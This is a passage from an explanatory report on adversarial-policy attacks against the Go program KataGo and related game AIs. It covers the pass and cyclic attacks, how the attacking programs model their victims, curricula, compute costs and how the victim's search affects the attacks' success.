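A-MCTS-S++ corrects a small inaccuracy in how A-MCTS-S models the victim. A square board has eight rotations and reflections, and a neural network does not give exactly matching outputs for all of them. Before choosing a move, KataGo runs its network on a random selection of these versions, converts the outputs back to the original orientation and averages them. It does this even when it plays without search, so A-MCTS-S models it slightly inaccurately even then. The finished cyclic adversary did no better with A-MCTS-S++ than with A-MCTS-S.

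A-MCTS-R, for "recursive", corrects the larger error. Whenever the adversary's search reaches one of the victim's turns, it runs a complete new search with the victim's network and settings. In the worked example, it would find that the victim refutes the trap 60 per cent of the time. The prediction can still be wrong in a single game, because the victim's search is partly random. The method also takes a great deal of computation. An adversary with 600 visits that simulated a victim with 4,096 visits would need up to about 2.5 million network runs for each move.

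The benefit of the better model depends on how well the adversary already copes with a victim that searches. The adversary that tricks KataGo into passing trained only against victims without search. It played the 2022 network, using 200 visits a move against the victim's 8, and won 15 per cent of games when it predicted replies with A-MCTS-S and 88 per cent with A-MCTS-R. Giving A-MCTS-S more visits did not help, because the larger tree was still built on the wrong replies. When the victim used 16 visits, the adversary won only 8 per cent of games even with A-MCTS-R.

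How much A-MCTS-R helps the cyclic adversary also depends on the adversary's training. An early version, whose victims had used at most 256 visits in training, won all its test games with A-MCTS-R and fewer with S++. A-MCTS-R did not help the finished version against victims with up to 128 visits, because the adversary already won almost every game with the sampled model.

Wang and colleagues examined the adversary's mistakes against a victim with a million visits. The adversary lost nine of 50 games, including five in which it had reached a won position. They went back to the last winning position in each of those five games and let the adversary choose again. With A-MCTS-S, it repeated its mistake every time, so the original errors were not bad luck. With A-MCTS-R, it found a correct move in two positions when it simulated a victim with 10 visits, in three with 100, in four with 10,000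 and in all five with 100,000.

This suggests a compromise that takes little compute. Simulating 100 visits at each of the adversary's 600 steps adds about 60,000 network runs per move, or 6 per cent of the number the real victim uses. Wang and colleagues recommend this for future work on victims that search a lot. Their evidence is thin, consisting of five positions and a series of matches between a weaker adversary and a victim with 8,192 visits, with 48 games at each setting. The adversary's win rate rose with the number of simulated visits, though not steadily.

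### Learning to predict the victim from its moves

The proposed A-MCTS-VM ("victim model") would avoid both the inaccurate predictions and the repeated searches. The attacker continues training a copy of the victim's network on the moves the victim plays against the adversary. If the victim searches, its moves reflect that search, so the copy could learn to predict with one network evaluation what A-MCTS-R computes with thousands. The copy would also train on the strange positions the adversary creates, which were rare in the training of the victim's own policy head.

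Copying the victim's network requires its weights. An attacker without them could start the predictor from random weights and train it only on observed moves, which would make the attack black-box. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) did this for the simulated robots that Gleave and colleagues had attacked.

One method trains three networks at once. An imitator learns to act like the victim. A discriminator learns to tell the victim's recorded actions from the imitator's, while the imitator learns to produce actions that the discriminator mistakes for the victim's. The adversary receives the imitator's prediction of the victim's next action as an extra input. It reacts to this one prediction, without a tree search over its own moves and the victim's replies.

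In a second version, the imitator also gets a reward for making the adversary do badly. Bui and colleagues added this because the imitator has few recordings to learn from early in training. The resulting predictor plays somewhat better than the victim, so it overestimates the victim's strength, whereas A-MCTS-S underestimates it.

Bui and colleagues tested both versions in four games, with 1,000 rounds each. The table gives the share of rounds won against the same victim by five opponents: an ordinary self-play opponent, the method of Gleave and colleagues, a later method that uses nearly the same reward as Bui and colleagues but no imitator, and the two versions by Bui and colleagues.

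| Game | Ordinary opponent | Gleave and colleagues' method | Later method without imitator | With imitator | With stronger imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick And Defend | 28% | 48% | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 56% | 68% | 58% | 67% |
| Sumo Humans | 7% | 22% | 36% | 73% | 72% |
| Sumo Ants | 39% | 10% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The fairest comparison is between the last three columns. The imitator doubled the win rate in humanoid sumo, helped a little in Kick And Defend and did not help in You Shall Not Pass, the game with the runner and the blocker. In Sumo Ants, the four-legged victim could easily force a draw by dropping to the ground, so the adversaries of all three methods learned to settle for draws. Gleave and colleagues had reported 86 per cent for their own adversary in You Shall Not Pass, where the table gives 56, so the figures can only be compared within the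 table.

To test how much the predictions contribute, Bui and colleagues hid the victim from the adversary, leaving the imitator's output as its only information about the victim. In humanoid sumo, the adversary with the stronger imitator still won 66 per cent of its games, while the two older methods fell to 1 per cent or less. The predicted action therefore gave the adversary most of the information it needed in that game. In You Shall Not Pass, the later of the two methods without an imitator also kept winning when blinded (65 per cent, down from 68), which fits the earlier finding that an adversary can win that game just by lying on the ground. For Kick And Defend, the paper's blinded and unblinded results are identical for all five opponents, including the ties, which looks more like a copying error than a finding.

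When the imitator and the adversary train together, the imitator sees the victim only in the situations that the current adversary creates, and these change as the adversary learns. The same difficulty would arise in Go. Bui and colleagues prove that the imitator's shortfall is at most a constant times the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ) between the adversary it trained with and the one it finally faces. If the adversary converges, the imitator does too. But the constant has (1 − γ)² in its denominator, where γ is the discount applied to rewards one step later. With γ at 0.99, a common choice, this multiplies the bound by 10,000, which makes it too loose to predict how well the imitator will do in practice.

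Bui and colleagues needed tens of millions of time steps to imitate their robots, and Wang and colleagues expect Go to need even more. An attacker may be able to collect that much data. The cyclic adversary trained on about a million games, so if the victim made around 100 moves in each, the attacker saw about 100 million moves. But those moves came from a long series of different victims, and a predictor trained from scratch would be least accurate early on, when the adversary is also weakest. Wang and colleagues did not test the idea.

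### Starting from random weights

Wang and colleagues had a second reason, besides the grey-box rule, for starting the attacker from random weights. A copy of KataGo already plays strong Go, and further training might only make it stronger. A random network starts without KataGo's playing habits and tries a wider range of moves, so it is more likely to find a weakness.

One side experiment suggests that an adversary can also find a weakness when it starts from trained weights. The researchers initialized an adversary from an early KataGo checkpoint and trained it against the 2022 network, to which they had added a rule against passing too early. The adversary learned to exploit this rule using seki, local standoffs in which whoever plays first loses stones. Because the victim could no longer pass, the adversary could steer it into positions where it had to play first. This adversary beat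 the victim with the added rule but lost to the normal network, so it had learned an exploit rather than simply become the stronger player. However, this was a single run, and the researchers had introduced the weakness themselves by adding the rule.

The adversary's network is also small, with 6 blocks of layers and 96 channels per block, while the 2022 network has 40 blocks with 256 channels. One evaluation takes about 0.7 billion arithmetic operations, compared with 33 billion for the victim, so most of the computation in a training game goes into running the victim. The adversary needs to handle only the positions that come up against one opponent, so it does not need a network that could rival KataGo's understanding of Go.

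A random network loses every game against a strong victim, so its value head can learn only that the adversary always loses. KataGo's extra outputs help because they include the final ownership of each point, which differs from game to game even when the result does not. All outputs share the same underlying layers, so the policy and value heads can also use what the network learns about ownership. Wang and colleagues credit these outputs with letting the adversary learn from lost games, though they do not report a run without them.

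### The curriculum

An adversary that starts as a random network would not learn to beat the 2022 victim from the extra outputs alone, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against older checkpoints and later raised the number of search visits. The adversary moves to the next victim in this curriculum when its win rate passes a threshold.

The adversary that gets KataGo to pass trained against six KataGo checkpoints in turn, all playing without search. The sequence started with checkpoint 127, the strongest of KataGo's 20-block networks, and ended with checkpoint 505, the 2022 network. The adversary moved on to the next checkpoint whenever it won more than half its games.

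This was an easier start than it sounds. Checkpoint 127 without search lost every game to a simple program that played random legal moves and passed when that would win. A random network could therefore win some games from the beginning. Once Wang and colleagues gave their victims the rule against early passing, random play no longer beat checkpoint 127. The curriculum for the cyclic adversary had to begin much lower and had 28 stages:

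| Stages | Victim checkpoints | Victim's network | Victim's visits | Win rate needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 39, 49, 63 | 6 blocks | 1 | 50% |
| 4–5 | 79, 99 | 10 and 15 blocks | 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 127 | 20 blocks | 1 | 50% |
| 7–11 | 200, 300, 400, 469, 505 | 40 blocks | 1 | 50% |
| 12–28 | 505 | 40 blocks | 2, rising in steps to 131,072 | 75% |

The first victim had a network of the same size as the adversary's and had learned from about 6.6 million recorded positions, against 2.9 billion for the 2022 network. In the last 17 stages, the network stayed the same, and the visits mostly doubled from one stage to the next. (Two steps were irregular, from 1,024 to 1,600 and then to 4,096.)

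The adversary seems to have found the victim's lasting weakness only after the early stages of the curriculum. In the test games, what it had learned against checkpoint 39 worked poorly against checkpoint 127 and the 2022 network. The early stages may have taught it the basics of Go and how to win at all.

The late stages of training use much of the computation. A victim with 131,072 visits runs its network that many times for every move, so each training game is very slow. The cyclic adversary trained on only 1.01 million games, less than 2 per cent of the 56.6 million that KataGo had trained on, but it used about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo. The pass attack, whose victims never searched, took 92,000 games and 20 V100 GPU-days. The cyclic adversary's training could also have stopped earlier, because after 1,206 of its 2,223 GPU-days it already won 94 per cent of games against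 the defended 2022 network with 4,096 visits, and the rest of the training added less than two percentage points.

### The approximate best response method

Predicting replies with the victim's own policy predates the attack on KataGo. Timbers and colleagues published the first version of their paper in April 2020. They wanted to measure exploitability in large games, including games with hidden cards.

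Poker researchers already had a shortcut called local best response. It looks a few moves ahead and then judges the position with a hand-written rule, for example that both players will check or call until the end of the hand. Its results depend heavily on the set-up. For one poker program, the estimate ranged from 496 to 3,763 thousandths of a big blind per hand, depending on which bet sizes the search considered. (The big blind is poker's basic forced bet.) Timbers and colleagues replaced the rule with a neural network that learns from games against the victim, and the shallow search with a full tree search. Each step of their search, which they call ISMCTS-BR, works as follows:

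1. Guess the hidden information. The search draws the victim's cards at random, with the probabilities that follow from how the victim has played so far.
2. Walk down the tree. On the attacker's turns, the search uses a selection rule like AlphaZero's. On the victim's turns, it asks the victim's policy for a move.
3. On reaching a new position, add it to the tree and take its value from the attacker's network. If the game is over, take the actual result.
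4. Update the averages along the path.

The first step uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the victim is equally likely to hold a king or a jack, and its policy raises 80 per cent of the time with a king and 20 per cent with a jack. After a raise, the search deals the victim a king in 80 per cent of its walks. An earlier form of this search ignored the victim's policy when drawing the cards, so it could miss the exact best response however long it ran.

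After the last walk, the attacker picks a move based on the visit counts, and its network trains on the visit shares and game results, as AlphaZero's does. Go and chess have no hidden information, so the first step is unnecessary, and the rest is very close to A-MCTS-S. One difference is that the published algorithm uses the network's value for every new position, whereas A-MCTS gives that value zero weight when the victim is to move.

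The search needs the victim's move probabilities, but Timbers and colleagues point out that an attacker can approximate them. If the victim is slow to query, the attacker can train a second network to imitate it. If the victim returns only a move, the attacker can query the same position many times and estimate the probabilities from how often each move appears. A poor imitation weakens the attack, but the attacker's result against the real victim is still a valid lower bound on the victim's exploitability. Similarly, A-MCTS's optimistic predictions can make the adversary lose games, but they cannot inflate its reported win rate.

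Timbers and colleagues first tested the method where exact best responses are known. In the 2022 version of their paper, they report that it achieved 98 per cent of the exact value against a random player in Leduc poker, 95 to 97 per cent in the card game Goofspiel and 96 to 99 per cent on small maps of the board game Scotland Yard. They also tested it against simple poker players that always fold, always call or always raise. The weakest result was 77 per cent, against a player that always raises in no-limit Texas hold'em with a restricted choice of bets. That figure is probably too low, because they had to divide by an upper limit on the exact value.

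In limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed, both methods could be compared with the exact best response. Against a random player, the exact best response wins 8,800 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while ISMCTS-BR won 7,960 and local best response won 5,690. Against a player that always calls, the exact best response wins 2,330. Local best response did slightly better than ISMCTS-BR there (2,310 to 2,270) because its hand-written rule happens to describe that player exactly.

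Random players and players with one fixed habit are easy to exploit, so these tests show that the method can find large weaknesses but not whether it can find rare ones. A harder test used a replica of AlphaZero playing Go. According to Wang and colleagues' account of that paper, the trained opponent won 90 per cent of games when the replica played without search and 65 per cent when it used 800 visits. If the opponent played both colours equally often, the replica's exploitability was at least 0.40 without search and 0.15 with 800 visits, out of a maximum of 0.5.

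It is unclear whether the second result is a win over a superhuman player, because the replica never played a human or KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength at 800 visits from its results against other programs, and the estimate depends on which program they start from. GNU Go, an old program without a neural network, gives a rating of 3174, around the world's top 300. Pachi, a stronger program that uses tree search, gives 3419 or 3813, depending on how long it searches. The best human was rated 3845. A third comparison, through the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, puts the replica slightly above Lee. An error of several hundred points in either direction would not be surprising.

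The two attacks also train differently. Timbers and colleagues made the victim harder to beat only by giving it more search, while Wang and colleagues also moved through its old checkpoints. Weaker checkpoints might have helped Timbers and colleagues in chess, where their attacker never won a game against the longer-trained versions of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues also repeated their attack after blocking the first weakness it found, and so found the cyclic attack. They attacked a public program, while Timbers and colleagues attacked DeepMind's private replica of AlphaZero and used about 128 of Google's TPU chips to generate games in each experiment, so few outsiders could check the AlphaZero result.

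### Attack algorithms from 2025 and 2026

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) applies parts of this approach to neural networks that learn chess only from written sequences of moves, without a board or a search. The attacker tries to make the network produce an illegal move. For each of the attacker's legal moves, the algorithm uses the victim's output to calculate the probability of an illegal reply, then plays the move with the highest probability. This is a one-step version of A-MCTS that uses the victim's own probabilities for its next reply but builds no tree and trains no network. The paper compares it with an older attack that plays the move to which the victim assigns the lowest probability. That attack leads the victim into unfamiliar positions but does not target a particular mistake.

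Like Wang and colleagues, *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes a fixed victim that the attacker can influence only by acting in the same environment. But it redesigns the adversary's reward during training, with the help of large language models, rather than keeping it fixed. It also looks for critical states, where a poor action by the victim does the most damage. The attacker sees the victim's observations as well as its own, which in Go would give it no extra information because both players see the whole board. Rewarding the adversary for reaching critical states might help if it loses every game at first, as a curriculum does. However, the method was not designed for victims that use tree search, and a search can correct the kind of single poor action that the method tries to provoke.

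The recent attack most similar to victim-play is in the card game Legends of Code and Magic. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) trains an attacker against frozen agents, some of which search before they move. The attacker starts from an existing policy rather than random weights, and continues training against one defender with a fixed set of 32 decks. When the researchers repeated an earlier attack on an agent called ByteRL, the attacker's win rate peaked at 97.0 per cent but settled at 90.1 per cent, close to the 90.4 per cent in the original work.

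They report both numbers because an adversary's win rate fluctuates during training, and the highest value is partly luck. Wang and colleagues also attacked with the strongest checkpoint from their run. They had tested each checkpoint in only 50 games, so chance could affect which one looked best. They then tested the chosen checkpoint in more than 1,000 games against each main victim, which removes most of the luck from the reported win rate.

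## What did the attacks achieve against KataGo?

Wang and colleagues found two ways to beat the 2022 KataGo network. Their first adversary gets KataGo to pass, and so end the game, while it is behind under the scoring rules. This attack works only when KataGo searches very little or not at all, and many Go players did not accept its wins. The team then added a rule to KataGo that prevents the attack and repeated the training. The new adversary wins by capturing a large ring-shaped group, and it works against KataGo at superhuman settings.

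### The pass attack

*Pass attack*, a page on the researchers' website, describes a typical game. The adversary walls off one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board and places weak stones in KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones, but it passes before doing so. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Go players discussed one published game in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a thread on the Online Go Server forum. That game ended this way after about 150 moves, with more than half the board still empty.

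Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, Black gets the whole corner, while most empty points in White's much larger area count for neither player because the stray black stones are still there. White scores little more than the stones it has placed.

The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's 2022 network playing without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 V100 GPU-days and about 92,000 games. However, Wang and colleagues estimate that the network without search plays like a weak professional, so this was not yet a win over a superhuman player.

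Wang and colleagues examined 250 games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and it won the three in which it did not pass. After KataGo's last move, its value head always gave it a winning chance above 99.5 per cent and predicted a win by 134.5 points on average. But the adversary could end the game at once and win by an average of 86 points. KataGo's high estimate of its chances was reasonable before the pass, when it could still have captured the stray stones, but wrong afterwards.

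The adversary's much smaller network predicted the results of these games far more accurately. Just before the end, its predictions had a mean squared error of 3.18, compared with 49,742 for KataGo's. The size of these numbers suggests that the errors were measured in points of score, which would make the typical errors about 2 and 223 points. A neural network can therefore learn to predict these results. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's network had not learned to do so because the games look very different from its self-play games.

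### The dispute over scoring

Under the rules that humans use, KataGo would have won these games. Several Go players argued in *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, that the adversary won on a technicality. In a game between humans, Black would have to agree that the stray stones were dead or play on and lose them. One critic compared the result to inventing a rule that five stones in a row win the game, then beating KataGo because it doesn't defend against that.

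Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo was playing by rules it had trained on. The matches used KataGo's modified version of Tromp-Taylor, the most common of the many rule sets in its self-play games. Wu estimated that this rule set made up a few per cent of the training data, or as much as 10 to 20 per cent counting rule sets that differ only in details irrelevant here, such as self-capture and ko. KataGo also has optional features for human opponents, including one that makes it pass sooner when the game looks finished. The researchers had turned these features off, so they do not explain the early pass.

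KataGo would have lost the published games under its training rules too. Some critics later suggested that the modification itself might explain the losses, because KataGo's rules don't require a player to capture dead stones inside pass-alive territory and the network might have learned that it could leave them there. But the surrounding groups in those games were not pass-alive, so this exception did not apply. At least one critic in the LessWrong discussion withdrew the objection after checking the definition of pass-alive.

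Another participant accepted that KataGo's network had made a mistake but doubted that it mattered. Positions like these are probably rare in self-play, and a network that used capacity on them might play slightly worse elsewhere. The network also doesn't need to recognise them, because even a short search can try two consecutive passes and find that the game is lost. The participant said Wu was untroubled for much the same reasons.

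Wu also tried to reproduce the attack. He confirmed that the network was vulnerable without search, but in the published positions he could not get KataGo to pass once it searched even slightly. This contradicted the first published results. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a 2022 workshop paper by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, had reported a win rate above 80 per cent against KataGo with nearly superhuman search. When they later repeated the tests with settings closer to those of real matches, the adversary could no longer exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more.

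Others complained that the finding was not new, since textbooks on multi-agent systems already explain that simple self-play can produce exploitable players. The researchers replied that most machine-learning experts they had asked beforehand expected the attack to fail.

The objection about scoring is right about human Go, but the network still misjudged positions under rules it had trained on. The objection about search is stronger, because people rarely use KataGo without search. The pass attack alone gives little reason to doubt KataGo as people normally run it.

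### Forbidding the early pass

To test whether the same method could find a weakness unrelated to passing, Wang and colleagues added what they call the pass-alive defence to KataGo's code. After the search, the defence removes passing from KataGo's options unless KataGo has no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory, at which point passing can no longer change who wins.

The defence also stops KataGo from playing inside that territory. Otherwise, KataGo might fill in its own eyes when barred from passing and lose groups that had been completely safe.

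The pass adversary lost all 1,600 test games against the defended network, which confirms that its earlier wins depended on KataGo passing. The defence made KataGo only slightly weaker in ordinary play. The defended network won 456 of 1,000 games against the undefended one without search, and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits. Wang and colleagues call the two about equally strong, but the combined results imply a gap of about 30 Elo points, which is too large to attribute to chance.

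In a seki, a player needs to be able to pass. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the rest of the board is settled, Black is ahead, and the bottom-left corner contains a seki with two empty points. If either player fills one point, the other fills the second and captures.

Black should pass, and the undefended network with 128 visits does so and wins by 8.5 points. The defended network is not allowed to pass, because the two points are legal moves outside its pass-alive territory. It plays on one of them, White captures the corner, and Black loses by 25.5 points. The adversary trained from an early KataGo checkpoint learned to exploit this weakness.

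The defence also makes KataGo play on long after a game is decided, which annoys human opponents. To build it, the programmers had to know about the weakness and have an exact test for when a pass is safe. They could use Benson's algorithm, which finds pass-alive groups, but the next attack had no such simple fix.

### The cyclic attack

The adversary trained against the defended network wins by capturing a group that forms a closed loop. *Game analysis*, another page on the project's website, covers one game in detail, with notes by Kellin Pelrine, a 6-dan player on the team. In this game, the adversary played White with 600 visits a move against the defended 2022 network, which used 1,600. The adversary was an earlier version than the one that produced the headline results.

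1. White played poor moves from the start, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its winning chance at over 90 per cent. At move 20, White began a small square group in one quarter of the board that a human would consider dead.
2. White played most of its other moves near the edges, which left the centre to Black. Black's stones gradually joined up around White's small group until they formed a ring.
3. From move 74, White used its apparently dead stones to help surround the ring from outside. This took more than 100 moves, and Black often played elsewhere. Pelrine suspects that Black ignored these moves because it was already so strong in that area.
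4. Until move 189, Black could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. It played elsewhere, White closed the trap, and the ring could no longer escape. The game lasted another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

White's small inner group makes the capture possible. It takes up space that the ring could use for eyes and fills some of the ring's liberties from inside. Black normally wouldn't need to remove such a group, because it cannot live on its own. But once White has surrounded the ring from outside, each player races to fill the other group's liberties first. Black needs to capture the inner stones in time or break through the outer wall. A participant in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* similarly explained that KataGo seems to assume the inner stones are dead, even when it cannot capture them immediately.

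Pelrine thinks that even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found one of the saving moves. Yet Wang and colleagues report that in typical games KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and collapses very late, often just one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates change more slowly and are less confident.

In another game, where KataGo used 4,096 visits, the estimate swung back and forth during a ko fight. It was 91 per cent at move 248, below 1 per cent at move 250 and above 99 per cent at move 254. It fell below 1 per cent at move 266, returned to 99 per cent at move 268 and fell again at move 272. The adversary captured the group on the next move and won by 140.5 points.

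### How the strategy developed

The adversary started using rings only later in training. A Go expert on the team sampled its games at roughly every 10% of the training run, five against each of four victims. In the early games, the adversary beat a very weak KataGo checkpoint by capturing groups whose liberties the checkpoint had misjudged, but the expert could not find a consistent plan in the adversary's play.

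After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was regularly beating the defended 2022 network without search. It lured KataGo into building a large group, usually not a ring, that had few liberties. Around this group, it set up many ko fights and single stones that KataGo could capture on the next move. KataGo's decisive mistake was often to fill one of the group's last two liberties to connect it to another group.

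The ring became the adversary's main strategy at about 270 million training steps. The adversary did not consistently beat victims that used search until near the end of training, at around 500 million steps, when it had learned to set traps further in advance. The method therefore found at least two exploitable weaknesses after the researchers blocked the pass attack, though both involve large groups that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe.

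### Win rates at superhuman settings

The table gives the main results for both attacks on the 2022 network. The adversaries always used 600 visits a move.

| Attack | KataGo version | KataGo's visits | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Undefended | 1 (no search) | 1,047 of 1,048 (99.9%) |
| Cyclic | Defended | 1 (no search) | 1,048 of 1,048 (100%) |
| Cyclic | Undefended | 1 (no search) | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |
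| Cyclic | Defended | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) |
| Cyclic | Undefended | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |

The last two rows matter most, because 4,096 visits make KataGo far stronger than any human. The adversary had trained only against defended victims, so it might have exploited strange behaviour that the defence had introduced, as the seki adversary did. But it did at least as well against the undefended network, which rules this out as the main explanation. Wang and colleagues also checked that it was not using the pass trick. (The win rate falls with much more search, though the adversary still wins most games.)

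An earlier version of the cyclic adversary, which reportedly won 72.6 per cent of games against KataGo with 2,048 visits, had already persuaded some sceptics on the OGS forum. One participant in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* thought the pass attack had mostly deserved its harsh reception, and called the cyclic attack's result a "redemption story".

Few of these games are close. *Cyclic attack*, the project's page of sample games, lists ten games against the defended network with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. It gives up most of the board to set up a capture, so it has almost nothing left if the capture fails.

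The team also studied ten games that the adversary lost to the defended network with 1,600 visits. In every one, the adversary got KataGo to build a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four games, it could have captured the ring at once or a move later but let KataGo escape, partly because it modeled KataGo's replies without search and so wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting the ring to another group.

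KataGo may have made these escapes without detecting the danger. According to Wang and colleagues, most of the moves also made sense as routine ways to finish a game that KataGo evaluated as winning.

### What the attacks cost

Training the pass adversary took very little computation compared with training KataGo. The cyclic adversary took more than a hundred times as much computation as the pass adversary and trained on about 1.01 million games, eleven times as many. Its training used 933 GPU-days on four types of Nvidia processor newer than the V100, equivalent to 2,223 V100 GPU-days.

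Wang and colleagues put this at 14 per cent of the compute used to train the 2022 network, and Tseng and colleagues put it at 10 per cent. The percentages differ because Wang and colleagues divide by 15,881 GPU-days, while Tseng and colleagues divide by 21,681.

The figure of 15,881 GPU-days is meant as a lower bound. It assumes that each later training position took only as much compute to produce as one from an earlier KataGo run. It probably took more, because full searches in the later training used 1,500 steps instead of 1,000, and the networks were among the largest KataGo had used. However, KataGo saves and reuses network evaluations, which cuts the compute needed for a search by 20 to 50 per cent. If it reused more of them in the later training, the true total could be below 15,881 GPU-days. The newer estimate is 37 per cent higher, which fits the original argument that the first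 figure was too low.

The next table applies Wang and colleagues' estimate (third column) and the newer one (fourth column) to several points in training.

| Adversary | V100 GPU-days | Share of 15,881 | Share of 21,681 | Result against the 2022 network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20.4 | 0.13% | 0.09% | 99.9% without search |
| First checkpoint of the cyclic run to beat it without search | 164 | 1.0% | 0.8% | Not yet using rings |
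| Cyclic, partly trained | 750 | 4.7% | 3.5% | 64.6%, defended, 4,096 visits |
| Cyclic, later in training | 1,206 | 7.6% | 5.6% | 94%, defended, 4,096 visits |
| Cyclic, final | 2,223 | 14.0% | 10.3% | 95.7%, defended, 4,096 visits |

An attacker who only needed to win most games could therefore have stopped after about a third of the total computation. On either estimate, training the adversary took far less computation than training KataGo, but 750 GPU-days is still a lot for a hobbyist.

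### Could a simple script do the same?

Perhaps KataGo loses to any opponent that plays strangely enough. To test this, Wang and colleagues wrote four simple programs that involve no learning:

- Edge plays random legal moves on the outermost free line of the board.
- Spiral also fills the board from the outside in, but in a fixed anticlockwise order.
- Random plays any legal move.
- Mirror Go copies the opponent's last move, reflected across a diagonal.

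If KataGo passes, each program passes too whenever that would win the game.

Edge did best of the scripts against the undefended 2022 network without search, winning 45 per cent of its games as White. The scripts almost never won as Black, and most of their wins were due to White's komi of 6.5 points. The pass adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points, so it had learned more than how to play oddly. None of the scripts did well once KataGo used at least four visits.

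All four scripts failed against the defended network even when KataGo did not search, apart from a very occasional win for Mirror Go. The cyclic adversary must therefore exploit something more specific than KataGo's unfamiliarity with bad moves. The researchers based the scripts on how their trained adversary behaved, but none was designed to build or capture a ring, so the tests don't show whether a simple program written for that purpose would work.

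### Smaller boards

Wang and colleagues report all their main results on the standard 19 by 19 board, but they also tested the adversaries on the smaller boards used in training. Against the undefended 2022 network with 8,192 visits, the cyclic adversary won only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger, the same sizes on which it builds its ring. Smaller boards probably lack space for the inner group, the ring and the outer wall. Lack of practice may also contribute, since boards smaller than 12 by 12 made up only 11 per cent of the training games.

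When KataGo's network played without search, the pass adversary beat it on every board size. On boards of 12 by 12 and smaller, the adversary sometimes played around the edge instead of settling in one corner.

### Losses to amateurs

Both adversaries are weak Go players. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 points as White. He beat the pass adversary even more easily.

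The team also let anyone play the cyclic adversary on the online server KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked about 17 kyu, a novice's level. Yet it beats a version of KataGo that is far stronger than any professional, so the results show the non-transitive pattern the researchers were looking for.

The comparison is not quite fair to the adversary. It predicted its human opponent's replies as if it were playing KataGo without search, according to *Human games*, the project's page on these matches, so it planned for moves that a human might never make. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would help much, because the adversary also does poorly against some other KataGo checkpoints. They did not test this with a model of human play.

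## Does more search protect the victim?

A little search stops the pass attack. The cyclic attack also gets weaker as the victim searches more, but the adversary still won most of its games at ten million visits a move, the most Wang and colleagues tried.

### Win rates by visits

Using 200 visits a move, the pass adversary won all 160 test games against the 2022 network playing without search. When the victim used 8 visits a move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15.3 per cent. Much of that drop came from the adversary mispredicting the victim's moves, because it assumes the victim plays straight from its policy head. When Wang and colleagues had the adversary simulate the victim's full search instead, it won 87.8 per cent of games against the 8-visit victim. At 16 visits, even this version won only 8 per cent, and at 32 or more, neither version could exploit the victim.

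More search weakened the cyclic adversary far less. The table shows its results against the undefended 2022 network. The confidence intervals were calculated from the numbers of games using the Clopper–Pearson method, which the paper also uses.

| Victim's visits | Games won by the adversary | 95% confidence interval | Search threads | Time per move at 6,500 visits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
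| 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) | 96–98% | 1 | 0.6 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 41 of 50 (82%) | 69–91% | 10 | 2.6 minutes |
| 10,000,000 | 36 of 50 (72%) | 58–84% | 1,024 | 26 minutes |

The fall from 97 per cent is too large to be chance. The difference between one million and ten million visits is only five games, so these tests don't show whether the last tenfold increase helped at all. (An appendix to the paper gives 76.7 per cent for ten million visits, presumably from a different set of games.)

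The researchers ran the search on many threads in parallel because a single thread would have taken far longer per move. Parallel search is somewhat weaker for the same number of visits, so ten million visits on a single thread might have protected KataGo better.

The adversary's wins were still lopsided when the victim searched with ten million visits. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows eight games at this setting. The adversary won six of them by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

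Wang and colleagues estimate, from a 2022 benchmark, that ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The faster times in the table use a speed from *KataGo speeds of different hardwares*, a thread on the Online Go Server forum. One user measured about 6,500 visits a second on an RTX 4070 graphics card with a newer, 18-block network, and warned that a poor choice of Nvidia software libraries can make a 5.3-fold difference. Even at 6,500 visits a second, KataGo would take about three days to play its 175 moves in a 350-move game. ELF OpenGo used less than a hundredth as many visits per move when it beat top professionals.

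### Why a short search stops the pass attack

Once KataGo has passed, a pass by the adversary ends the game. The search scores a finished game by the rules, so the value head's mistake no longer matters.

Suppose the value head rates the position after KataGo's pass at 0.99. On the next visit to that position, the search tries a pass by the adversary, which loses the game for KataGo, and records a 0. The average for KataGo's pass drops to 0.495, and a second visit with the same result lowers it to 0.33. If other moves are still rated close to 0.99, the search favors them, and KataGo plays on and captures the stray stones.

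All this takes only a few visits if the search tries the adversary's pass early. Eight visits may not be enough, which would explain why an adversary that predicted the search correctly could still win.

### Why search overlooks the move that saves the ring

In the cyclic attack, the game continues for more than two moves after the mistake. The search detects the danger only if it follows the right moves all the way to the capture. Until it reaches the capture, it relies on a value head that rates the ring as safe and a policy head that guides which moves it explores.

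An invented case shows how long a good move can wait. Take the selection rule with α = 1. The favoured move has a value of 0.60 and a policy probability of 0.5. The move that would save the ring has a value of 0.55 and a probability of 0.001. Say the favoured move has received practically all of the N visits so far. The search first tries the saving move when

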